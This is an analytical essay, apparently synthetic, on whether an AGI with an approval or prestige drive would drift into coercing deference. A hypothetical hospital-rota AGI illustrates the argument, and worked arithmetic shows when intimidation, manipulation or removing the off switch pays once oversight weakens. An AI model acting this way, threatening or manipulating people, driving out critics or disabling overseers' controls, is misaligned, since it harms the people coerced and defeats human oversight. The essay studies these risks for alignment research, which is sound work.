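# Whether an AGI Built to Seek Approval or Prestige Would Come to Coerce Deference

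## Dominance, prestige and the proposal to give AGI a drive for approval

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers do not yet know how to give such a system motives that people could safely live with. One idea is to make it care what people think of it, since much of people's own honesty and helpfulness seems to depend on caring what others think. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) examines this idea at length. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build AGI. An approval drive is a part of an agent's reward function (the rule that scores how well things are going) that gives a higher score when people seem to feel positively about the agent or its acts. Nobody has built an AGI with such a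 drive, so claims about how one would behave are inferences from people, simpler AI systems and theory.

Suppose a hospital puts an AGI in charge of its staffing rota, and the AGI earns reward whenever the staff look up to it. At first it earns this reward by doing the job well. It gives nurses the leave they asked for and fills gaps in the rota before anyone notices them, and people thank it. Then it happens to cut the shifts of a nurse who had complained about it. Her colleagues fear the same treatment, so they compliment the AGI more than before and stop arguing with its decisions. If the reward counts only praise and obedience, the AGI has found another way to earn it. Would it go on to frighten staff deliberately, and could its designers define the reward so that causing fear doesn't increase it?

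### Two routes to status

Henrich and Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), distinguished dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that others give freely. Most of their paper is a theory of why prestige exists. They argued that natural selection favoured people who could identify the most successful individuals around them and copy what they did. Copying works better at close range and over a long time, so learners also evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with the people they wanted to copy, roughly exchanging deference for access. Once enough people do this, a newcomer can save effort by copying the people others already defer to.

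In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich describe dominance as the part of social hierarchy that comes from actual aggression or from threats and intimidation. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) includes nonviolent threats, such as withholding resources, which an AGI in charge of a rota could readily make. Cheng explains in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that the admired person in a prestige hierarchy may repay deference with useful knowledge or with contributions to the group. By contrast, a follower who gives way to a threat mainly benefits by avoiding the harm.

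The distinction between dominance and prestige has held up fairly well. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026) reports that in every study that measured both and accounted for their statistical overlap, each separately predicted a person's rank or influence. Both routes work for men and women. Tracy helped develop the theory, so the review is not neutral, and it cites a 2021 exchange in which other psychologists disputed the place of dominance in human hierarchies. The shortage of brain evidence matters more to anyone hoping to copy the brain's mechanisms for prestige. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), the evidence is mainly behavioural, and almost no brain-imaging study isolates freely conferred deference from social rank in general.

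*Rebels with a cause?* (2023) describes fear as producing passive submission. Among people, fear is a poor way to get others to grant influence willingly, because they tend to dislike the person who frightens them. Preferences for dominant leaders do rise in some conditions, such as economic uncertainty and conflict between groups. People's dislike of those who frighten them ought to count against coercion for any agent whose reward depends on people's feelings, but the reward might not register that dislike.

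Prestige is also not proof of merit. The 2019 study of naturally occurring groups found both kinds of hierarchy, and neither was related to task-specific knowledge. Tracy and Witkower describe experiments in which participants answered hard trivia questions with money at stake, and could copy the answers of a group member who was secretly working for the experimenters. Participants copied far more often when that person displayed pride than when that person looked neutral, ashamed or happy. So people can willingly defer to someone who only appears to merit it, and an agent that seeks prestige could learn to create that appearance.

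*Social status part 2/2* (Byrnes, 2024) recasts the distinction between dominance and prestige in terms of who leads and who follows. If two people disagree about dinner, the one whose preference carries more weight is "mostly leading". In Byrnes's toy model, the two people's shares of leading add up to 100%, so one can lead more only if the other leads less. In a typical case of dominance, both want to lead, and one gives way for fear of offending the other. In a typical case of prestige, the follower wants the other person to lead, out of liking and admiration. Both cases can end in the same choice of dinner, so telling them apart requires knowing what the follower would have done without the fear.

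Byrnes calls dominance and prestige caricatures, and a lot of deference fits neither. An employee may calculate that flattering the boss will win favours. Someone may let a colleague take charge of moving an expensive machine so that the colleague gets the blame if it breaks. A tourist follows a guide because the guide knows which rivers to avoid. Much of the deference that a capable AGI received would probably resemble the tourist's, because people would go along with the AGI when it was usually right, and this would make the deference that came from fear harder to spot.

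Admiration also changes what the admirer wants. In one of Byrnes's examples, a fan learns which bar a pop star would like to go to and immediately wants to go there herself. This is ordinary prestige, with no threat or trick. Approval can therefore be free of fear and still depend heavily on the influence of whoever receives it, so distinguishing prestige from manipulation (changing what people believe or want by bypassing or misleading their judgement) requires some care.

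He guesses that people have separate innate drives to be admired and to be feared. In the *Notes* he sees basically no use for the drive to be feared in making AGI safe, and would leave it out. Such an AGI would therefore take no pleasure in frightening anyone. It could still have a reason to coerce people, because leading is useful for getting nearly anything one wants, including approval.

### Reward, ratings and brain-like AGI

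Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and reward. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Usually the quantity to maximise is a sum over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. An act that costs some approval today can therefore still pay, if it secures enough approval later. The algorithm also has no access to what the designers meant. If a grateful nurse's thanks and a frightened nurse's thanks both score 1, training treats them alike.

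Programmers can write the reward function by hand or build it from people's judgements. In learning from human ratings, which chatbot developers use widely, people score or compare an AI system's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This already crudely resembles a drive for approval, because the reward depends on whether a person liked the output. But people rate single outputs during training, so the system need not develop a lasting interest in its reputation.

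Byrnes's "brain-like AGI" is a hypothetical system that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. It would use model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent builds a predictive model of the world and plans with it, while a learned critic judges how promising each thought or plan is. On this view, people have a reward function made up of innate drives, by which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In an AGI, programmers could write whatever reward function they liked into the source code. Byrnes regards that choice as by far the most important place to intervene to make such a system safe.

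He does not expect large language models to reach AGI, so he aims at a different design. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he grants that these models already behave somewhat as if they had an approval drive, because so much of their training consists of imitating people. He takes no position on whether they would still behave this way as they get more powerful.

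### Approval Reward and the case for building it

Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for his hypothesised human version of the drive. It fires most strongly when two people are interacting and paying attention to each other. Each finds it rewarding when the other seems to feel good and unpleasant when the other seems to feel bad. The reward then generalises to similar situations, including merely imagining an absent person's reaction. The opinions of people one likes or looks up to, whom Byrnes calls "friends and idols", count for more than those of others.

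Byrnes derives much of human behaviour from this. If you feel warmly towards someone who has just helped you, that person has a reason to help, to seek credit for it and, by the same logic, to avoid blame. Wanting to impress people in general leads to prestige-seeking. Wanting to act as one's friends and idols would think proper leads to following norms and shunning those who break them. Byrnes thinks it also produces pride in keeping to a norm when nobody is watching. The brain circuit he proposes for all this is a hypothesis, and he says the details are not settled.

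Approval Reward differs from most reward functions in AI because it involves an imagined audience. *6 reasons* contrasts it with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button after seeing it follow the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive and ruthless streak underneath, rather than come to think well of rule-following. The button responds only to what the owner sees, whereas Approval Reward, on his account, responds to a person's own thoughts, so merely contemplating something shameful can feel bad. If he is right, an AGI's behavior depends heavily on which of the two an engineer manages to build, and a scheme that rewards it for visible praise is much closer to the button.

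Byrnes motivates the proposal with a scenario in which someone has worked out how the brain produces intelligence and built a powerful AGI that pursues its goals without caring about human welfare. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, attempts to halt development have failed, and the programmers want to know what reward function to write. People are the only available example of intelligent agents that are sometimes kind. Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too.

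Byrnes thinks kindness alone is not enough. A second human drive, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to believe that others are happy, but an AGI with only that drive might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Approval Reward would discourage this, because people would object and an agent that cares about their opinion has a reason to respect the objection. *6 reasons* extends the point to deference in general. Most people find it obvious that if those you are helping hate how you help, you should try another way. Byrnes credits Approval Reward for that intuition, and he expects an AGI based on reinforcement learning to lack it unless programmers deliberately put it in.

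He says that nobody currently knows how to write Approval Reward into an AGI, and even a faithful copy might turn out differently in a system that did not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. He also says that we probably do not want AGIs that seek status, but status-seeking comes from the drive he hopes to copy. If the AGI learns what to value from particular people's approval, he expects something like a conventional status drive, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval". The problem remains whether the AGI seeks immediate approval, which will lead it to flatter people, or eventual approval, which gives it a motive to brainwash them.

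Even Byrnes, the main proponent here of an approval drive, supports it only with heavy qualifications. He would keep some wish for approval from real people, because he thinks it supports things like respect for democratic fairness. He would balance it against other motives, above all pride in being truthful, but does not know what the right balance is. He says he hates the overall plan he currently prefers and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of look worse.

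### What "drift" can mean

To say that an approval drive might drift towards coercion can mean several different things, and the hospital rota has a version of each.

The agent may find new tactics. Its reward and values stay the same, but its options change. When all it could do was fill gaps in the rota, good service was the best way to earn praise. Once it has a say over pay and dismissals, it has other ways to get praise. In the *Notes*, Byrnes stages a dialogue with himself in which the pessimist describes an extreme case, where a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans, then rebuild their brains so that they could adore it more. The flaw in such an agent was there from the day it was switched on, but showed only once the agent became powerful enough.

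Or its learned values may shift from respect to the signs of respect. An agent learns its values from whatever has tended to come before reward. In the early months at the hospital, respect and its outward signs came together, so experience gave the agent little reason to prefer one over the other. Byrnes suspects that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how an agent comes across directly affects what the other person does next, and a predictive learner tracks that. An agent that has come to value smiles and an absence of complaints will be content with a frightened nurse's smile. Taking away its power over her pay would stop it from acting on that preference but wouldn't remove the preference.

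Finally, the drive may change. Programmers might edit the reward function, or the agent might edit its own or build a successor without the drive. Most goal-directed agents would have a reason to protect their goals. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that people don't protect the desires they get from Approval Reward in this way, because they are generally happy to change in ways that their friends would admire. He nonetheless thinks that his proposals for AGI would survive self-modification if they worked at all, though he says he has not thought about it very carefully. An AGI that had lost its approval drive might well coerce people, but not for their approval. The worry about coerced deference concerns an agent that still has its original drive but whose tactics and values have changed.

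## When coercion pays better than earned respect

The programmers of an approval drive have to compute its reward from something they can measure or estimate, such as smiles on a camera, ratings in a staff survey, or a model's guess at what each nurse is feeling. Several different courses of action would usually produce the same signal. An agent that maximises reward estimates the average reward from each, subtracts what it would lose by taking that course, and picks the one with the highest total. So if fear also produces the signal, the hospital's AGI will choose between good service and intimidation by comparing these totals.

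Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Alignment of Language Agents* that firms and other organisations are notorious for "rewarding A, while hoping for B", and that AI developers make the same mistake. Here the designers hope for respect but reward whatever their signal picks up.

### Hutter's warning about threatened teachers

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, devised a theoretical agent called AIXI as a model of ideal reward-seeking intelligence. At step k, AIXI takes the action that maximises its expected total reward from then on,

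rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ

where m is the last step of its life. To work this out, AIXI considers every computer program that could have generated what it has seen so far, and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. Nobody could run AIXI, because the calculation is uncomputable. It is still useful for asking what an extremely capable agent would do if it cared about reward and nothing else.

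In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening the people who give them out. He thought any successful AI would bring this problem, whether or not it resembled AIXI. He was less worried that AIXI would hack directly into its own reward input, since that would probably harm its long-term survival, which is much the same reason most people avoid hard drugs. He offered no such reassurance about threats, which an agent can make without endangering its survival.

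Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, reports in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Hutter had already raised the possibility in a 2005 book, for any advanced AI that gets its reward from people. Hutter returned to it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), where he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, released into society. He listed social questions about the robot, including whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but gave no argument on that point. He also asked whether pure reward maximisers would be psychopaths or friendly. He left that open, and thought many of the answers would depend on the robot's upbringing.

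So Hutter warned of this in a few sentences each time, but proved nothing about threats. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes the same idea in terms of hacking. Earlier writers had worried that an agent would hack the code or sensors that supply its reward. If the reward comes from human feedback, the agent has an incentive to "hack" the human.

### Deference, shows of approval and admiration

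How easily an AGI can earn reward through fear depends on what its designers chose to measure. Suppose they measure deference by counting how often staff go along with the AGI's decisions. A nurse who accepts a bad shift because she's afraid of losing other shifts really has deferred. The count is correct, so better cameras or a more perceptive model of her feelings wouldn't stop the AGI from being rewarded for frightening her. An AGI that seeks deference will therefore turn to coercion as soon as threatening people is easier than persuading them.

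Measuring shows of approval, such as smiles, thanks and high ratings, is a little better, because a frightened nurse's thanks are fake and somebody might detect that. But if her colleague lost shifts for looking resentful, she will try hard to look convincingly pleased, and the more frightened she is, the harder she will try.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. The more intelligent machines would then learn whatever made people happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, as he later recounted in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence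 could also build recognisers that were more accurate than people and wouldn't be fooled by such pictures.

That is a reasonable answer to the smiley faces, and a recogniser that good might also detect a forced smile. But Hibbard later found a different fault in his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily. The fault remained even though he had by then changed the target from expressions of happiness to "long-term life satisfaction", which is much closer to what anyone would want for people. His 2015 book illustrates the fault with an AI that earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it keeps getting the reward whether it helps him or not.

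An approval drive aimed at admiration itself has the same weakness. Suppose the designers could somehow compute the reward from what each nurse really thinks of the AGI. Frightening a nurse would mostly fail, since people tend to dislike whoever frightens them. But the AGI could still manipulate her by hiding its mistakes, taking credit for other people's work, or arranging for her to hear only from colleagues who like it. Her admiration would be real, so the reward would be correct by its own definition.

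Manipulation may also be harder to detect than intimidation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of an attempt to influence them, and cites earlier work that treats it as the main difference between manipulation and coercion. A threat works only if the victim knows about it, so any victim could report it. The nurse who has come to admire the AGI through a year of selective information doesn't know there is anything to report.

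Hibbard's 2001 column contains another idea close to the distinction between prestige and dominance. He thought it could be dangerous to program machines to want to be with people, and suggested rewarding them when people want to be with the machines. They would then try to "attract our company, but not try to force themselves on us". A machine would get no reward for holding people captive, because captives don't want its company. But it could still be rewarded for driving away someone's friends until it is the only company left. Hibbard also wrote that machines must have no values in their own interests, which would seem to count against an approval drive, since such a drive is partly about the agent's own standing.

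The designers must also decide whose approval counts. Hibbard warned that a machine maximising average human happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. At the hospital, the AGI could raise its average approval by making life so unpleasant for its critics that they resign. This works even if the reward measures sincere admiration, because the people the AGI coerced are no longer in the average. Hibbard's later design keeps dead people in the average with a score of zero, so that the agent gains nothing by their deaths. A hospital could also score nurses who leave as zero, but this would penalise the AGI even for those who retire happily.

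### The break-even point

The following numbers are invented and only show how the choice works. The hospital's AGI can try to win a nurse's approval, as measured by its signal, in one of two ways.

- Earning her respect brings a reward of 10 with probability 0.7 and costs 4 in effort. On average the AGI nets 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3.
- Intimidating her brings the same 10 with probability 0.9 and costs 1. With probability d, somebody retaliates, which costs the AGI 50. On average it nets 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 50d = 8 − 50d.

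The two strategies are equally good for the AGI when 8 − 50d = 3, which gives d = 0.10. It does better by earning respect if the chance of retaliation is above one in ten, and by intimidation if the chance is lower.

Now suppose the hospital gradually hands over more of its administration, and that each step makes retaliation less likely.

| What the AGI controls | d | Net from intimidation | Net from earning respect |
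|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a rota for managers to approve | 0.30 | −7 | 3 |
| Sets the rota; managers hear complaints | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets the rota and handles complaints | 0.04 | 6 | 3 |
| Also decides pay and dismissals | 0.01 | 7.5 | 3 |

The reward for approval is 10 in every row, and nobody has edited the agent's code. A hospital that tested the AGI at the first stage would find it courteous and might promote it for that reason, but the promotion would make coercion more rewarding than earning respect.

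Byrnes gives a human example of this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He considers himself more scrupulous than average about honesty, and says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which comes to mind because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. In his dialogue with himself, his pessimistic side argues that a superintelligence could devise lies with no plausible chance of getting caught, and that Approval Reward can only "wring some cooperation" out of people of comparable power. His optimistic side answers that the drive also produces pride in one's own virtues, which doesn't depend on the odds of getting caught. The arithmetic above leaves out pride, so it describes only the part of an approval drive that the pessimist has in mind.

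The agent may be able to increase its own power. Hibbard expects advanced agents to keep secrets, spread misinformation and create situations too complicated for people to follow, because these help an agent achieve its goals. Each of these tactics would also lower d. He also expects such agents to find it useful to be liked, respected or feared, since each adds to their influence. Kenton and colleagues note that even an agent that can only produce text might manipulate its human gatekeepers into giving it control of physical equipment. They add that more capable agents may exploit their objectives more efficiently, which leaves people less time to intervene.

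But capability improves honest work too. If the AGI got so good at rotas that earning respect succeeded 95% of the time at a cost of 1, it would net 8.5, and intimidation would net less even with no risk of retaliation. So growing capability does not always favour coercion, and a lot depends on which route improves faster. Good work can probably earn only so much approval, because some wishes conflict. If two nurses both want Christmas off and the ward can spare one, no rota will please both, but a threat might get both to thank the AGI.

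The numbers also depend on the reward target. The 0.9 success rate for intimidation makes sense if the target is deference or a show of approval. If the target is sincere admiration, intimidation might succeed one time in twenty, for a net of −0.5 before any retaliation, so the AGI would not use it. Manipulation that succeeded 80% of the time, with 2 deducted for carrying it out, would net 6 − 50d, where d is now the chance that someone exposes and punishes the manipulation. That beats earned respect whenever d is below 0.06.

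### Coercion without practice

An agent that plans can choose intimidation without ever having tried it. It needs to know that people fear losing pay and that frightened people do as they are told, and it could learn both by watching an ordinary workplace. It then imagines cutting the nurse's shifts, predicts the result and compares it with the alternatives. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that this kind of planning lets people come up with unusual plans that bring high reward on the first attempt, and he gives the example that people sometimes launch coups.

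A trial-and-error learner has to intimidate someone by chance before it can learn that intimidation works, as the AGI did in the original hospital story when it happened to cut a complainer's shifts. This may never happen. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system might not act on an incentive in its training, including limited data, too little training and settling on a strategy that is better only than similar ones. Byrnes also grants that reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best available strategy in a complicated environment.

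Such a learner may also rely on out-of-date experience. If it tries intimidation once, early on, and somebody retaliates, it records a loss of at least 41 in the example, and it might then avoid threats even after d has fallen to 0.01. A planner would notice that circumstances had changed. The trial-and-error learner could therefore behave well for longer, but only because it had not learned that it could now get away with threats.

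The learner could still come to coerce through a series of small steps. Byrnes suggests that sycophancy blurs into manipulation, and manipulation into mind control, so a system could move from one to the next by following its reward. After readers commented, he gave this point less emphasis and acknowledged that it was not decisive. The learner could also pick up a general habit of working out what will score well, which would make it something like a planner. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which such reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The model doesn't represent coercion, so it supports the general mechanism at most.

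Byrnes thinks that the obvious remedy, punishing the agent when it is caught making threats, teaches it to avoid getting caught. He compares it to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for each of several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting outside, we would expect him to leave. The punishments taught him about his chances of escaping but didn't make him want to escape any less. In the hospital example, punishment gives the AGI a better estimate of d.

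All of this assumes that the agent wants the reward, or something very near it. An agent that had come to value respect for its own sake wouldn't treat a frightened nurse's thanks as worth 10. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes argues against relying on an agent to develop that value. He imagines a machine that gives you cookies when some arbitrary thing happens. You don't start to care about the arbitrary thing, and you would take the cookies directly if you could do so without bad consequences. The optimist in the dialogue replies that language models trained on human ratings don't seem to behave this way, and cites research in which a model appeared to be trying to be harmless rather than to score well. The pessimist disputes that interpretation. The assumption that the agent wants the reward is therefore a gap in the argument for coercion, and the cookie analogy doesn't close it, because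 people already like cookies before they encounter the machine.

### Whether coercion defeats itself

Coercion can be inefficient because frightened people may work worse, hide information and eventually rebel, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might see that earning respect works better. This is the most natural objection to the prediction that an AGI would coerce deference, but it depends on conditions that an approval-seeking AGI may not meet.

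Bad work lowers the agent's reward only if the reward depends on the work. Suppose the reward includes patients' approval, and frightened nurses treat patients so badly that the AGI loses another 6. Intimidation then yields 2 − 50d, which is worse than 3 at any level of risk. If the reward counts only what the nurses say about the AGI, careless nursing doesn't reduce it unless the hospital closes or somebody blames the AGI. Machines might eventually do the nursing as well, in which case the AGI would still need people to approve of it but wouldn't need them to do their jobs well.

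Hidden information is a more interesting problem because the coercer may not know what it's missing. A frightened nurse doesn't mention that the night shift is dangerously short-staffed, or that she has written to the regulator. The AGI might therefore believe that d is 0.02 when it is really 0.2, and choose intimidation when earning respect would have worked better. This makes coercion a worse strategy, but it only deters an agent that understands the problem beforehand. An AGI that doesn't will still threaten the staff and then face their retaliation. The problem is also smaller if the AGI can read everyone's messages.

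The example already includes rebellion, as d and the cost of 50, so this part of the objection holds where people can still act together against the AGI, get help from outside or switch it off. Human groups have checks of this kind on bullies. A reader of Byrnes's essay *6 reasons* argued similarly that deception isn't worth it because other people are hard to fool and fake billionaires usually get found out, then asked whether the same would be true for an AGI. The reply was that there were strong reasons for concern that Approval Reward wouldn't work on AGI, but no airtight proof that it couldn't.

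A reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that a risk-averse AI would almost never want to plot a takeover, and gives constant absolute risk aversion as an example. An agent of that type scores a net result x as −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more caution, so a large loss counts for much more than an equally large gain. In the hospital example, with a = 0.1 and assuming that retaliation is equally likely whether or not the threat works, the break-even point falls from d = 0.10 to about 0.005. The cautious AGI would keep earning respect in every row of the table, but it would still switch to intimidation if the chance of retaliation fell below that point. Nobody has shown how to make sure that an AGI ends up with such preferences.

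Finally, cooperation may pay more in the long run. Hibbard notes that an agent will sometimes calculate that cooperating with others serves it best, as game theorists have studied in detail. To see when, suppose the AGI deals with the same staff every month. Earning respect nets 3 a month. Intimidation nets 8 a month, but each month there is now a probability d that the staff switch the AGI off for good, in place of the one-off cost of 50. If γ is the discount on each later month, the totals are

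earning respect: 3 / (1 − γ)

intimidation: 8 / (1 − γ(1 − d))

and they are equal when d = 5(1 − γ) / 3γ. For an impatient agent with γ = 0.9, intimidation pays as long as the monthly risk is below about 19%. For a patient one with γ = 0.99, it pays only below about 1.7%. A patient agent has more to lose, so it behaves better while people hold the off switch.

The same patience makes removing the off switch more valuable. If d were zero, the patient agent's total from intimidation would be 800, against 300 from earning respect, so it would give up as much as 500 at the outset to remove the switch. The impatient agent would give up only 50. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe the general form of this incentive, in which a reinforcement learner gains by acquiring power to intervene in the supply of its own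 reward. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that a recommendation system can't get someone addicted in a single step, but might over many steps. Long-run thinking therefore favours cooperation only while the agent would lose more than it gained by taking control.

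## How fear would register in a human-like approval drive

In the break-even calculations, the AGI got the same reward for a frightened nurse's thanks as for an admiring nurse's. The human drive that Byrnes wants to learn from probably works differently, because on his account it responds to how the other person seems to feel, and frightened people don't usually seem to feel good. Copying this drive would therefore provide some protection against coercion that counting compliments does not, though how much depends on the details of the mechanism.

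### The hypothesised circuit

Byrnes described the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and released a preprint version under the same title in 2026, which he still presents as a sketch. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate rules and supplies the rewards, but it can't interpret what the cortex has learned. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, your cortex represents the news as an unlabelled pattern of activity, and something has to turn that pattern into a pleasant feeling.

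Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and gaits switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A learned predictor extends the signal to people who aren't in the room. When the signal comes on, attention to your own bodily feelings briefly drops. Another predictor has learned from your own experience which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and which with displeasure. For a fraction of a second, this predictor works on thoughts about the other person, so its output estimates what they feel.

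The circuit then turns this estimate into reward. A setting that Byrnes calls "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" determines the reward's sign, so a friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad. Physiological arousal scales the reward by how much seems to be at stake with this person. You might feel equally warm towards your neighbour and your boss, but your boss's mood will affect you more.

Byrnes claims that the circuit that produces compassion and spite also produces the desire for approval, with no extra parts. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments that person is almost always thinking about you. You therefore learn to want people to feel good while they think about you, which is close to wanting them to like and admire you. Someone whose circuit fired mostly when other people were thinking about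 something else would end up more compassionate and less keen on approval. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes applies this to AGI, suggesting that watching a lot of YouTube could give it sympathy, but that a drive for approval would require live people who talk to it and judge it.

No part of this circuit detects why the other person feels good. Byrnes argues that innate social reactions can respond directly only to someone's apparent feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the innate part of your brain can't use that fact, because it has no concept of a saxophone, or presumably of a threat to someone's pay.

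The cell groups in this account are conjectural. Byrnes guesses that the person signal comes from somewhere in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as those for hunger and fullness do, but he doesn't know where they are. He is confident about the two-part division of the brain and the innate person detectors, and feels fairly good about the method of reading feelings. He describes the social circuits built on top of these as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

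The evidence for the circuit is thin. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them, but he grants that something simpler, like a reward for hearing happy squeaks, could explain such behaviour. When a reader of *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposed psychological experiments to test the theory, he replied that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out, so the theory's good fit with everyday experience is only weak evidence for it.

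### Four nurses

A toy version of the circuit multiplies three numbers:

reward = sign × importance × perceived feeling

The sign is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Importance runs from 0 to 10, and perceived feeling from −1 (miserable) to +1 (delighted). Byrnes doesn't think the real relationship is this simple, since very high arousal can feel bad by itself. Suppose the hospital's AGI has such a drive and meets four nurses, each with an importance of 5 and each thinking about the AGI at the time. The numbers are invented.

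- Ann sincerely admires the AGI, because it runs the rota well.
- Ben is afraid of losing his shifts, and it shows.
- Cath is just as frightened as Ben, but she smiles and flatters the AGI, which believes her.
- Dan used to dislike the AGI, which has since altered his brain so that he adores it.

| Nurse | Actual feeling | Perceived feeling | Reward if a friend | Reward if an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
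| Ann | +0.8 | +0.8 | +4 | −4 |
| Ben | −0.8 | −0.8 | −4 | +4 |
| Cath | −0.8 | +0.8 | +4 | −4 |
| Dan | +1 | +1 | +5 | −5 |

If the AGI regards all four as friends, Ben's obedience adds nothing to its reward and his fear subtracts 4. This is better than a reward that counts compliance, because it gives the AGI a reason to reassure him. But it also gives the AGI an equally good reason to make him behave like Cath. Suppose the AGI cuts the shifts of anyone who looks unhappy. Ben's fear subtracts 4 at every meeting until he learns to smile convincingly, and after that he adds 4 at each one. If he takes ten meetings to learn, and would otherwise have been mildly annoyed and subtracted 1 per meeting, intimidation produces more total reward after the sixteenth meeting. If good work would have won him over from the start, as it did Ann, intimidation always produces less.

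Cath's fake smile works only if the AGI believes it. A human-like drive has an advantage over a camera that detects smiles, because it also responds to the agent's own thoughts. An AGI that had frightened Cath on purpose would know why she was smiling, and that might make the smile less rewarding. The smile might still be somewhat rewarding, because the circuit relies on a quick learned association, and a good enough smile could outweigh what the AGI knows. An AGI that had frightened her by accident wouldn't know why she was smiling.

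Dan is a harder case because he really does adore the AGI. It knows what it did to him, but there is no false belief to correct, so any penalty has to come from something else, such as Ann's horror or the thought of how Dan would have objected beforehand. Byrnes expects an approval drive to discourage an AGI from putting people on heroin drips against their wishes, but with Dan the drive gives the AGI reasons both for and against altering him. One furious objection before the operation subtracts 5 from the AGI's reward, while a year of daily adoration afterwards adds 1,825. The AGI could also alter Ann to remove her horror.

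The table also leaves out relief. Suppose Ben receives an automated notice that his job is at risk, and the AGI then meets him and tells him it has saved his job. He is delighted and is thinking about the AGI, which is when the circuit is most sensitive. The circuit would register his genuine pleasure even though the AGI had arranged the notice. Imagining his fear as he read the notice might carry some penalty for the AGI, but probably a smaller one than seeing his fear in person.

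Programmers wouldn't have to copy the brain's way of reading feelings. They could give the AGI emotions of its own, or let it watch people and then find and label the concepts of emotion it had formed. Byrnes leans towards labelling, which could help with Cath if the AGI has separate concepts for being pleased and looking pleased, and the programmers attach the reward to being pleased.

But he sees a dilemma in keeping such labels up to date. If new labelled examples keep arriving, they will eventually stop matching what the programmers intended. In the hospital, frightened staff might report that they were happy, and the AGI would learn to read fear as happiness. If the programmers stop the updates, the old labels may lose their original meaning as the AGI's understanding of the world keeps changing.

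### When the sign turns negative

The results reverse if the AGI regards the nurses as enemies. Ben's fear now adds 4 to its reward, so it has a reason to frighten him and to want the fear to show. Cath's smile subtracts 4. The AGI has no reason to do to an enemy what it did to Dan, because an enemy's adoration is unpleasant. A negative sign would therefore discourage brainwashing but encourage open cruelty. Byrnes uses the term Provocation Reward for the reward people get from an enemy's displeasure when the enemy is thinking about them, and says it makes them want to pick fights.

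The approval drive could itself lead the AGI to see nurses as enemies. Byrnes hasn't worked out exactly how the friend-or-enemy setting changes, but he suggests that it shifts towards "enemy" for someone who causes you unpleasant feelings. Criticism is unpleasant for an agent that wants approval, so if a nurse kept complaining about the rota, the AGI would come to see her as an enemy and would then enjoy frightening her.

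The setting can also flip within a second or two, depending on what you attend to. Byrnes's example is Genghis Khan, who seems like an enemy when you think about the people he killed and like a friend when you think about his talent for leadership. Because people partly control their attention, he thinks they partly choose how to see someone, and tend to choose whichever way feels better overall. An agent with full control over the setting could always pick the sign that paid, and its reward would become

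reward = importance × |perceived feeling|

so it would enjoy everybody's feelings, including their misery. People don't have that much control, and some take pride in showing compassion to their enemies. It would be unwise to count on either limit in an AGI.

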